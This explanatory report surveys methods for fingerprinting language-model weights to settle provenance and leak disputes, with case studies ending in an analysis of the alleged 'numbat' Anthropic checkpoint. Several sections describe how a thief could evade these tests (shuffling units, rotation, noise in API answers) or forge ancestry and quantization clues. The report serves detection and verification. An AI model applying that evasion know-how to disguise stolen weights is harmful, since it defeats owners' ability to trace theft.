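A judge can compare disputed weights directly with those of a candidate model. The evidence is a fingerprint intrinsic to the weights, so a rival has no key to forge. HuRef, the method based on invariants, measures such a fingerprint but can fail to detect it after enough further training.

### Matching coordinates before comparing weights

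Zeng designed AWM to survive long retraining. It lines two models up and then compares them:

1. Take the tokens that both models know, and write each model's embeddings as a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate of the residual stream.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every column of one table and every column of the other. Ignoring signs, find the one-to-one pairing of columns with the highest total.
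3. Where a matched pair has a negative similarity, flip the sign of one column.
4. Apply the same reordering and sign flips to the query and key matrices in every layer.
5. Compare the matrices using centred kernel alignment (CKA), and average the results over all layers.

CKA ignores any rotation inside the attention heads, which the matching can't undo. Let $X$ be a query matrix with one row per coordinate of the stream. CKA uses only the table $XX^{\top}$, which holds the inner product of every pair of rows. A thief who rotates the queries replaces $X$ with $XU$, and the table stays the same:

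$$(XU)(XU)^{\top} = XUU^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$$

The score is essentially the correlation between the two models' tables. It is close to 100% for a lightly fine-tuned copy and close to 0% for an unrelated model.

Zeng tested AWM on 60 related pairs of models and 90 unrelated pairs. The related pairs included ten for each of six kinds of further development: fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, adding images or sound, and "upcycling", which copies parts of a model to build a larger one. The unrelated pairs were all the possible pairings within a group of ten 7-billion-parameter models and within a group of ten 13-billion-parameter models. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, and no unrelated pair scored above 1.5%.

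Zeng reports the related pairs in standard deviations from the unrelated average. The last column of this table converts AWM's figures back into similarities:

| Derived model | Further development | HuRef, standard deviations | AWM, standard deviations | AWM, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning | 44 | 355 | 99.9% |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion more tokens | 8 | 250 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.5 trillion more tokens | 0.6 | 135 | 38% |
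| Llama-3.2-1B | Pruned from an 8-billion-parameter model and retrained | 0.3 | 12 | 3.8% |

Qwen2.5-Coder's further training was almost three times as long as all of Llama 2's training, yet AWM still clearly connects it to its parent. The connection for Llama-3.2-1B is less secure than 12 standard deviations suggests. The highest score for an unrelated pair was about four standard deviations above the average, and 90 draws from a bell curve would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time. That pair was OpenLLaMA and OpenLLaMA2, two versions from one project, so a benchmark mostly of models from different companies may understate how high unrelated models can score.

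AWM needs both sets of weights and takes under 30 seconds on one graphics card. Its matching step can't undo a rotation of the whole residual stream. Ashkboos and colleagues proved that such rotations can leave the outputs unchanged, although Zeng argues that the normalisation step generally rules them out.

### Spectra, samples and internal activity

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces GhostSpec, which compares two models' singular values instead of matching their coordinates. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each of its main directions. A rotation changes those directions but not how much the matrix stretches along them. For each layer, GhostSpec multiplies the query and key matrices together, and the value and output matrices together, so that changes inside the heads cancel. It then rescales the largest singular values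 of each product to run from 0 to 1 and measures the distance between the two models' curves. If one model has more layers, an algorithm finds the best alignment between the layers and adds a penalty for each one it skips.

On 55 pairs, GhostSpec's best F1 score, which counts both missed relatives and false alarms, was 0.9867 (74/75), meaning it recognised 37 related pairs and made one mistake. But Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on those same pairs, so one fixed in advance would probably do worse. Singular values leave out all information about direction, and unrelated models can have similar curves. Meta's Llama-2-13B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.78, not far below the 0.87 for Qwen2.5-14B and its own coding version.

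GhostSpec and AWM need whole matrices, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file. The tool always samples the same positions and compares the sample with stored samples from 37 base models. It looks at how similar the weights are, how their typical size changes from layer to layer, the normalisation scales and biases, and the singular values. A formula turns these four signals into a probability. The tool reports a relationship at 0.90 or more and labels 0.50 to 0.90 suggestive.

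In the main test, all 13 related models scored at least 0.94 against their actual parent, and none of the 107 comparisons between unrelated models scored above 0.66. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no comparison fell in the suggestive band, but 0.66 is inside it. They fitted the formula to artificial models and advise against taking the exact probabilities literally. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, the 48-layer model built from Mistral's 32 layers, because it can't yet align models of different depths. Reordering or rotating the weights defeats three of its four signals.

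Sampling the same positions in every model also lets the tool work out what went into a merge. Merged models are usually close to weighted averages of their parents, so their samples are too. The parents often share a base model $x_0$, and subtracting it leaves only what each parent's own fine-tuning changed:

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0)$$

Here $y$ is the merged model's sample, the $x_i$ are the parents' samples and the $\beta_i$ are their shares. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the fit gave 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29. The same fit could reveal which public models a hoaxer had blended, if the verifier tried all of them.

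Other tests compare the activity inside two running models, which reordering the weights doesn't affect. But models trained on similar text come to process it similarly, which weakens these tests. REEF, for example, gives both models the same 200 prompts and compares their internal states with CKA, a measure of similarity. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* shows that the usual CKA formula gives 0.976 for two sets of random numbers with 200 prompts and 8,192 coordinates. A corrected formula gives 0.001. Even with the correction, seven models that don't descend from one another scored between 0.61 and 0.80. A small Qwen3 model was slightly closer to a Qwen2.5 model than to its own instruction-tuned version.

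*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's attention shifts when one word reverses the meaning of a sentence, for example when "never" becomes "always" in a statement about parallel lines. On 60 such pairs of prompts, models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B on up to 700 billion tokens scored above 0.98 for similarity to it, while unrelated families scored below 0.22. However, FuseLLM-7B, which had learned to match MPT-7B's outputs, scored 0.79 with that model, although a direct comparison of their weights found no similarity. A fake that a hoaxer distilled from a laboratory's model might therefore appear related to it.

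### Odds from the symmetry of training

None of these scores comes with a proven probability that an unrelated model would pass. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) derives one from how training works. A layer's hidden units start as random draws from the same distribution, and standard training rules treat them all alike, so shuffling the units before training would produce the same model with its units shuffled. Every order is therefore equally likely, and the orders in two unrelated models can match only by chance.

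To run the test, a verifier pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If one model is a fine-tuned copy, unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. An unrelated model would produce that order once in 24 tries with four units, and once in 3.6 million with ten. Real layers have thousands of units, so the agreement doesn't have to be perfect. Zhu and colleagues measure the agreement with a rank correlation, turn that into a p-value (the chance of a result at least as extreme if the two models had independent random starts) and combine the p-values from all the layers.

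The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. Many of the p-values were below $10^{-307}$, too small for the software to represent normally. The test found no connection between two 7-billion-parameter models trained for the study on the same data from different random starting weights.

The guarantee holds as long as at least one of the two models has the symmetry, so a developer that knows how it trained its own model can trust a low p-value whatever the other party did. A training rule that gave units different learning rates based on their position would break the symmetry.

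A thief can avoid this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues added a second one. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of input weights, called "gate" and "up". The verifier runs both models on the same text and pairs their units twice, first by the activity of the gate weights and then by that of the up weights. The two pairings agree in a shuffled copy, because shuffling has to move both sets of weights together, but should agree only by chance in unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues have no proof that the results are true p-values, but for the 141 unrelated pairs of models they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be.

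Unlike a threshold set on a benchmark, which depends on the models included, Zhu and colleagues' exact p-values depend on the rules of training. But an accusation based on a p-value of $10^{-307}$ is far more likely to be wrong than that number suggests, because someone may have tested the wrong file or the software may have a bug. A low p-value also rules out only independent starts. Two companies that had each fine-tuned the same public model would get a low p-value even if neither had copied the other.

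### What a perfect benchmark score can prove

If a test's true false positive rate is $p$, the chance of no false alarms in 107 independent comparisons is $(1-p)^{107}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/107} \approx 2.8\%$$

At 95% confidence, modelDNA's perfect record rules out rates above 2.8%, but the true rate could still be one in 50. The same calculation gives limits for its missed relatives and for AWM:

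| Result | Highest error rate consistent with it |
|---|---|
| modelDNA: no false alarms in 107 comparisons | 2.8% |
| AWM: no false alarms in 90 | 3.3% |
| AWM: no missed relatives in 60 | 4.9% |
| modelDNA: no missed relatives in 13 | 21% |

To show that the false positive rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million independent comparisons without an error.

These comparisons aren't independent, so the real limits are higher. AWM's 90 unrelated pairs come from just 20 models, and each model appears in nine pairs, so one model with an unusual structure could cause up to nine errors. Using each model only once would give ten pairs, and no errors in ten pairs is consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. The 90 pairs provide more information than ten independent pairs but less than 90 independent pairs. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting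 for Large Language Models* similarly gets 120 pairs from 25 checkpoints. In modelDNA's test, CodeLlama and Nous-Hermes are each compared with Mistral, but both descend from Llama 2, so the two comparisons are nearly the same.

A court would also have to consider how plausible the claim was before the test. Suppose that one rumoured leak in 100 is genuine and that the test recognises every genuine one. With a false positive rate of 2.8%, the chance that a match is genuine is

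$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.028} \approx 27\%$$

With a rate of 0.1%, it would be 91%. Searching a large collection for matches produces more false alarms. Bin Adil and Aamir put the number of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, at 2.9 million. Even with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, a search of the whole site would flag about 290 unrelated models.

However, these limits are the same whether a model passes narrowly or overwhelmingly. An AWM score of 99% is much stronger evidence than a limit of 3.3% suggests, because no unrelated pair has scored anywhere near that. The limits matter most for scores just above the threshold, where a heavily pruned or retrained copy is likely to fall.

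### Weights hidden behind an API

A company that runs a stolen model as a service doesn't have to show anyone the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's answers. The tester sends short random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models, and records the first token of each reply. The tester declares the suspect a descendant only if its tokens agree with the possible parent's significantly more often than with any control's.

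The tests were run on two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, using 3,000 prompts. When they had to pick a model's parent from a set of candidates, 90% to 95% of the relationships they declared were real, and they found 80% to 90% of the real ones. Nearly all the declared relationships were real when someone had already named a suspected parent, as in most leak disputes.

Sending more prompts found more descendants but also caused more false alarms. Suppose that the suspect gives the same answer as the possible parent on 42% of prompts and as the closest control on 40%, only because the suspect and the possible parent were trained on similar text. The difference is 0.9 standard deviations with 1,000 prompts, which is not significant, but 2.9 with 10,000, which is. The p-value correctly shows that the similarity is real, but similar training data can explain it as well as common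 ancestry can.

The choice of controls also matters. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the declared relationships were real on one benchmark and fewer than 10% on the other. The second benchmark included models specialised for fields such as medicine or programming. A medical model needs other medical models as controls, because otherwise any two medical models look related.

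### Attackers who know the test

Few of these methods have faced someone determined to defeat them:

| Method | What the verifier needs | Deliberate evasion considered |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | Both models' weights and some shared tokens | Reordering, sign flips and rotation within heads |
| GhostSpec | Both models' weights | Reordering, scaling, and fine-tuning to change the singular values |
| modelDNA | Samples of both models' weights | None tested |
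| Zhu and colleagues' exact test | Both models' weights, with the same architecture | None, and shuffling defeats it |
| Zhu and colleagues' second test | Both models' weights, and the means to run them | Shuffling, and retraining layers from scratch |
| ATTNDIFF | Access to the attention inside both running models | Training against some of the test prompts |
| Nikolić and colleagues' test | Answers from both models and suitable controls | None |

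Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with an extra reward for moving its singular values away from the original's. They report that it was difficult to change the values much without harming performance. A result from one small model is weak evidence about a frontier model, and someone who stole a frontier model might have far more computing power.

Zhu and colleagues tried a more severe attack on their second test. They replaced one of the 32 feed-forward blocks in Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, with a randomly initialised block twice as wide, and trained the new block to imitate the old one. They did this separately for every block. The test still linked the new blocks to the corresponding ones in Llama 2, apparently because learning to imitate a block recreates much of its internal structure. A thief who retrained all the blocks together, along with the rest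 of the model, might have more success but would need much more compute.

Nikolić and colleagues assume that whoever customised the model doesn't know about the test, and acknowledge that someone who knew could add noise to the answers. Adding noise, like deleting words from replies, works only while the thief keeps the model behind an API.

### Which model came first

Similarity is the same in both directions, so a strong match between leaked weights and a rival's model doesn't show whether the rival copied the laboratory or the laboratory copied the rival. Zhu and colleagues also can't tell whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. Bin Adil and Aamir point to two projects, MoTHer and Model Atlas, that use the distances between weights and assumptions about how model families grow to reconstruct family trees, including which model descends from which. Undocumented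 merges and distillation remain open problems for both projects.

A third model can help show how models A and B are related. Suppose everyone agrees that a public model C is older than both. Separate rounds of fine-tuning tend to change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so the squared distances roughly add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem. If the squared distance is 9 from C to A, 16 from A to B and 25 from C to B, then A lies between C and B, and B probably descends from A. If A and B are instead the farthest apart, they are probably separate descendants of C.

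A rival who obtains B can fake this pattern by undoing a random half of the changes that separate B from C and presenting the result as their own earlier model. The undone and remaining changes affect different weights, so they are exactly at right angles and the squared distances add up perfectly. The fake would probably still work as a model, because DARE, a common merging method, also discards changes at random.

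Quantization leaves a similar clue about which file came first, because rounding the original weights produces the quantized file, but nobody can recover the lost digits from it. A rival who has only the quantized file can fake this clue by adding small random amounts that disappear again in rounding, then calling the result the original. To establish which file came first against a dishonest party, a judge needs evidence that existed before the leak, such as a dated commitment to the weights.

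### When the original is secret

Outsiders who don't have the laboratory's original weights can still compare the leaked files with public models. A strong match would expose many hoaxes, but it could also mean that the laboratory built its secret model on the public one. If nothing matches, the files could be the secret model, an imitation trained from scratch on its outputs, or an obscure model that wasn't included in the comparison.

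A leaked model's resemblance to the laboratory's published models might suggest a common maker. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested whether pairs of different-sized models from one series could be distinguished from pairs with independent origins. AWM did worse than chance, which isn't surprising, since it looks for inherited weights and models in a series may not share any. The paper's own "Trace" score compares how the overall size of the weights rises and falls from layer to layer in each model, and it separated the two groups much better.

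Such a match is weak evidence of a leak, because another company may have trained its model in a similar way. A hoaxer could also change much of the pattern by rescaling paired weights.

If the laboratory offers the model as a service, outsiders can compare the service's answers with those of the leaked model. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs one model's scores for every possible next token but only text from the other. The paper assumes that the owner has the scores and the suspect model is behind an API. In a leak the roles could be reversed, because anyone can run the leaked weights to get the scores, and the laboratory's service would supply the text. The method also assumes that nobody has altered the service to avoid recognition, but a laboratory that wanted to deny a leak might alter it.

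## Real disputes and alleged leaks

Watermarks have played almost no visible part in public disputes about where a model's weights came from. People have usually settled these disputes with an official copy, a confession, training records or a detail that an impostor was unlikely to know.

### Leaks that someone could confirm

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Because Meta had already sent out official copies, outsiders could check the leaked files without its help. James Vincent reported in The Verge that one researcher, Matthew Di Ferrante, had compared the two and found that they matched. Meta didn't deny the leak, and it later asked websites to remove copies. Nobody needed a watermark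 to identify the model as Meta's, though a different mark in each researcher's copy might have helped Meta identify whose copy had leaked.

Miqu was harder to identify. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model, to Hugging Face in quantized form only. Users suspected that it came from Mistral, a French AI company, because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and gave similar answers. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on X. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer and described the files as a quantized and watermarked version of an old model.

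Mensch added that Mistral had retrained this model from Meta's Llama 2, so the files were both a derivative of a public model and a company's unreleased work. A comparison with public models would probably have linked miqu to Llama 2, and a sceptic could have wrongly taken that as proof that a hobbyist had fine-tuned Llama 2 to sound like Mistral.

Mensch did not explain how the watermark worked or say whether it had identified the customer. Per-copy marks are meant to trace leaks like this one, but Mistral could also have used its records of who had received that version. Mensch's word settled the matter for the public, and it was credible because the admission was embarrassing.

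Around 1 August 2025, files for a 120-billion-parameter model attributed to OpenAI appeared briefly on Hugging Face. Users saved the configuration, a file that lists a model's dimensions. It listed 36 layers, a residual stream 2,880 numbers wide, and 128 "experts" per layer, which are parallel feed-forward blocks, only a few of which process each token. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, with the same dimensions. A width of 2,880 is unusual, and outsiders could not have looked it up, so the configuration almost certainly came from someone with access to the real one. The match doesn't show that the weights in the first upload were identical to the released ones, but that question no longer mattered after the release, so nobody needed a watermark to answer it.

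### Accusations of copying

In May 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that reads images as well as text, and said they had trained it for under $500. Users soon accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The two models had nearly the same code and configuration, with some names changed, and one accuser reported that Llama3-V behaved like MiniCPM with a little random noise added to its weights.

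The most telling evidence was that Llama3-V, like MiniCPM's model, could read characters from a collection of ancient bamboo strips at Tsinghua, and made similar mistakes. The MiniCPM team had scanned and labelled the characters and had not released the data. Two of Llama3-V's developers apologised in early June and withdrew the model. The bamboo data worked much like the secret prompts that some developers train into their models, though nobody had designed it as a watermark. By itself it couldn't rule out distillation, since a model trained on MiniCPM's answers might also have learned to read the strips, but the shared code and similar weights made that much less likely.

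Huawei's Pangu dispute did not end that way. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's newly published Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured the spread of the attention weights in each layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two layer-by-layer patterns. Huawei denied building Pangu on another company's model and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. An anonymous letter, supposedly from a member of the Pangu team, then alleged copying within the company.

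Critics replied that the same measure also gave high scores to models with no known connection. This is unsurprising because, although both models have 48 layers, 48 points along a smooth curve are not 48 independent pieces of evidence. If the spread rose steadily from the first layer to the last in two unrelated models, the correlation would be 1, however different the individual weights were. The letter might have been genuine, but outsiders couldn't verify its author's identity or its claims, and neither side's public evidence settled the case.

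The dispute over Solar Open also began with a weak measure. The South Korean company Upstage released this 100-billion-parameter model at the end of 2025 for a government programme to build domestic AI. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs another Korean AI company, Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. The main evidence was a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the two models' normalisation scales.

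These scales are nearly all positive and tend to cluster around a common value, so two unrelated sets of them point in almost the same direction. If each scale is an average $\mu$ plus independent variation with standard deviation $s$, the expected similarity is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + s^2}$$

When each model's values vary by a tenth of their average, two unrelated models score 0.99 on this measure. Subtracting each model's average first would bring the score close to zero. Another developer made the same comparison with Microsoft's Phi, an unrelated model, and also got high scores.

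Upstage held a public session the next day and showed checkpoints and training logs as evidence that it had started from random weights. Ko apologised soon afterwards. The starting loss in such logs is informative because an untrained model that gives each of $V$ possible tokens an equal chance has a loss of $\ln V$, or about 12 for a vocabulary of 200,000. A model that starts from someone else's trained weights normally has a much lower starting loss. Giving it a new vocabulary would raise that loss, but the loss would probably then fall unusually fast. The checkpoints are stronger evidence than the logs, since a company could invent a log, and outsiders can compare the checkpoints with GLM and with one another.

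### The "numbat" upload

Around 1 November 2026, an anonymous account called burner22 uploaded what it presented as a stolen checkpoint of Anthropic's next top model. In *numbat*, burner22 describes a model with about 14 trillion parameters, 114 layers and 1,224 experts, stored in 772 files that total 7.72 terabytes. When asked how they got it, burner22 answered only, "Can't say more than what's already in the repo."

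Two days later the claim reached the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026) announces a leak in its headline, but says further down that nobody had independently verified that the weights were Anthropic's.

burner22 offers a codename, a plausible design and files that agree with one another as reasons to believe the claim. A forger could have supplied all of them.

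The codename Numbat was already public. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had accidentally exposed the code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* quotes a programmer's note in that code about removing a section "when we launch numbat", and *Inside Claude Code* also lists Numbat as an unreleased model. Anyone who followed the news could have copied the name during the following seven months. The name would have been good evidence, as the odd width of 2,880 was for OpenAI's model, only if burner22 had used it before the code leaked.

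The name may even count slightly against the claim. Programmers who write a reminder about a launch usually expect it fairly soon, but burner22 describes a model still in pretraining more than half a year later. However, Anthropic might have delayed the model or reused the name.

The design is no harder to invent. It combines two ways for a model to draw on earlier text, Gated DeltaNet and multi-head latent attention. Both methods were already public, and Chinese companies had used them in open models, though the Phoenix article speculates that the combination is Anthropic's own secret design. Dividing 14 trillion weights by 114 layers and 1,224 experts gives about 100 million weights per expert in each layer, which is reasonable, but anyone planning a fake could do the same division.

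burner22 says that Anthropic's evaluation team converts checkpoints to NVFP4, a 4-bit format, so that they fit on fewer Trainium2 chips. This is odd because Trainium2 is Amazon's chip and NVFP4 is NVIDIA's format. According to Umans' *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, the format exists because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can calculate with it directly. It would still save memory on other chips, so the story is possible, but a team using Amazon's chips would have less reason to choose it.

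### Files that agree with one another

burner22 also reports that every number in the files decodes correctly, that the file sizes match the index, and that the supplied program has a place for every block of weights. These checks can catch a damaged download. They can't distinguish a trained model from noise.

NVFP4 stores each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and each group of 16 weights shares a scale. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.021 becomes 2.1, which rounds to 2 and decodes to 0.02. Encoding 0.02 again gives 2. This happens whether the 0.021 came from training or from a random number generator. A forger could write the model's program first, fill it with random weights and save the result with ordinary software. Every name, shape and size would then agree automatically.

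The upload also includes evaluation results and roughly the last 400 steps of a training log. Anyone could fabricate such a log, and without the training data and a series of checkpoints, nobody can repeat the steps to check whether they produce these weights.

Even a model's enormous size proves little. A user called tsfrm uploaded *vacuum-16t*, a model with 16.5 trillion parameters, all of them zero. Its declared size is 8.25 terabytes, but tsfrm sent only about 692 kilobytes because Hugging Face transfers identical blocks only once. The same method was used for *leviathan-19t*, which has 19 trillion parameters.

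If burner22's description is right, numbat's files are not all zeros. A forger could still fill one file with random numbers, reuse them in the other 771, and send only about 10 gigabytes, but comparing the files would reveal the repetition. The forger could avoid this by filling every file with fresh random numbers. Uploading all 7.72 terabytes would then take about 17 hours at one gigabit per second.

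### Fourteen trillion or 6.8 trillion

Hugging Face's page for numbat shows 6.8 trillion parameters, less than half the number that burner22 claims. Storing the weights in 4 bits explains most of the difference, which would otherwise look like a careless forger's mistake.

Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains that a program can get the number and shape of a model's weights from a short description at the start of each file. A 4-bit format packs two weights into each byte, and the description counts bytes, so a program that doesn't unpack them finds half as many weights. The same effect appears with a genuine model, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528-NVFP4*, whose page lists 397 billion parameters, while the original DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

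The fit is imperfect. The DeepSeek page shows 59% of the true number, and numbat's shows 49% of the claimed one. Part of the difference comes from the scales. Each group of 16 weights takes eight bytes plus one for its scale, or 4.5 bits per weight, as Umans states. If the counter includes the scales, the count should be at least nine items for every 16 weights, or 56%, and higher if some weights are stored at higher precision.

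The total size of the files helps to narrow this down. Let $q$ be the number of 4-bit weights and $b$ the number of 16-bit weights, both in trillions. The files hold 7.72 trillion bytes, so

$$\tfrac{9}{16}\,q + 2b = 7.72$$

If the page's count excluded the scales, then $\tfrac12 q + b = 6.8$, and the two equations give a total of about 13.5 trillion weights. If it included them, then $\tfrac{9}{16} q + b = 6.8$, and the total is 11.4 trillion. Nearly all the weights could also be in 4-bit form if the count covered only part of the upload, and burner22 did tell users that files were still arriving.

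| What the page counted | Weights implied |
|---|---|
| Packed weights without scales | 13.5 trillion |
| Packed weights and scales, with 0.9 trillion weights in 16-bit form | 11.4 trillion |
| Packed weights and scales, but in only 88% of the files | 13.7 trillion |

The first and third rows both round to the 14 trillion that burner22 claims. The first also fits numbat's page, which, unlike NVIDIA's, does not list the scales' own 8-bit format among its number types. So the lower count does not prove a hoax, but it isn't evidence of a real model either, because whoever writes the descriptions controls the count, as the two models made of zeros show.

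### Matching the weights to a random number generator

A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. If a forger filled the files with random numbers generated from a guessable seed, such as 0 or 42, someone else could regenerate the numbers, convert them to NVFP4 and compare them with the upload.

An exact match would be overwhelming evidence that the matching weights were generated, not trained. Suppose, generously, that an unrelated 4-bit value would match a quarter of the time. The chance that 1,000 values in a row match is then $4^{-1000}$, or $2^{-2000}$. Even someone who tried all $2^{64}$ seeds of a common generator would have at most a $2^{-1936}$ chance of finding such a match by accident. A single large matrix contains millions of values, so an accidental match across the whole matrix would be even less likely.

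Developers also start real models from random numbers, so a match with a checkpoint saved before training would prove nothing. But burner22 says this checkpoint comes from step 1,830,000 of about 1.96 million, and by then training would have changed practically every weight the model uses. A real checkpoint can contain a few random numbers that training never changes, for example in the embeddings of tokens that never occur, so the match would need to cover the model's main weight matrices. It would also need to cover more than one file, because a forger could mix noise with real weights, and so could a thief who wanted to spoil a copy before showing it off.

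Such a match would need no help from Anthropic, and anyone could repeat it. Nobody would have to search Anthropic's checkpoints for the file, because a short program can produce it. We would learn very little from failing to find a match, since a forger who used a long secret seed could produce files that nobody would ever match to a generator.

Noise can be detected in other ways, though. Trained embeddings, unlike random ones, place related words close together. A trained matrix also usually has a few singular values far larger than those of a random matrix of the same size and spread. The most direct test is to run the model on ordinary text. With numbat's vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, giving every token equal probability produces a loss of $\ln 131{,}072 \approx 11.8$, and a model that was 93% of the way through pretraining should have a far lower loss. The files are too large for an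 ordinary computer's memory, but they average about 68 gigabytes per layer, so a tester could run the model slowly by loading one layer at a time. A low loss would show that the model had been trained, but not that Anthropic had trained it.

As of early December 2026, no such test appears to have publicly settled the case, and Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed or denied the claim. Amodei wrote in November that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the company's delay in pretraining. The theft of a nearly finished frontier model would surely be such an incident, but his statement was about the reasons for the delay, not these files. On the public evidence, a hoax is much more likely than a leak, mainly because burner22 has offered nothing that only a thief could have, but the question remains open.

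Anthropic could quickly check whether the weights are its own without using a watermark. burner22 names the exact training step, so the company would need to convert only one checkpoint and compare a few blocks of weights. Anthropic has never said publicly whether its checkpoints carry a watermark.

### Popularity and the risk of looking

Numbat's page at one point showed 68 likes and 5,846 downloads in the past month. Such figures are poor evidence that anyone has checked the files. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer described a fake with much higher figures in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Someone had copied the description of Privacy Filter, a real OpenAI model, and added instructions to run a program. The page reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.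 HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were almost certainly inflated. It found that all but ten of the accounts that liked the page had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated.

The program only appeared to load a model. On Windows, it downloaded software that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The most dangerous step was in a function whose name suggested it verified the files. HiddenLayer exposed the fake by reading the code and tracing what it downloaded, so it hardly mattered whether the weights were OpenAI's. Hugging Face removed the page.

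burner22 also supplies programs and gives instructions for loading the model that allow them to run. There is no public evidence that they are malicious. But the weights are in a format that other software can read without running the uploader's code, and people who want to test a supposed leak should start there.

### What decided each case

| Case | Claim | What decided it | Part played by a watermark |
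|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | The files were Meta's | Comparison with an official copy | None known |
| Miqu, 2024 | The files were Mistral's | The chief executive's confirmation | Mistral said there was one, but not what it revealed |
| OpenAI's 120B model, 2025 | The files were OpenAI's | Release of a model with the same dimensions | None known |
| Llama3-V, 2024 | Copied from MiniCPM | Shared code, unpublished training data and an apology | None, though the data served a similar purpose |
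| Pangu, 2025 | Derived from Qwen | Not settled publicly | None |
| Solar Open, 2026 | Derived from GLM | Checkpoints, logs and a flaw in the accuser's measure | None |
| False Privacy Filter, 2026 | The upload was OpenAI's model | Analysis of the program | None |
| Numbat, 2026 | The files are Anthropic's | Not settled publicly | None known |

The accusers in both the Pangu and Solar Open disputes relied on summaries of the weights, which discard most of the information that distinguishes one model from another. They had the full weights of both models and could have compared matched units instead. In the leaks other than LLaMA, people had no original to compare until the company supplied one or made a statement. So the least data was available for the methods that work best in experiments when the origin was most uncertain.

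These eight cases are weak evidence that watermarks are useless, because they include only disputes that became news, and most involved models whose developers had no known watermark to look for. A company that traces a leak with a watermark may deal with the customer privately and keep the method quiet so that the next leaker doesn't try to remove it. Mistral's watermark might have worked without leaving any public evidence.

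The list also omits stolen models that were never published and copies disguised so well that nobody suspects them. Cases that ended quickly are over-represented among the clear ones, because a company was willing to confirm, a culprit was willing to apologise, or the accused developer had records to show. A frontier laboratory that wants to stay silent about a secret model would not provide a confirmation, an apology or records.
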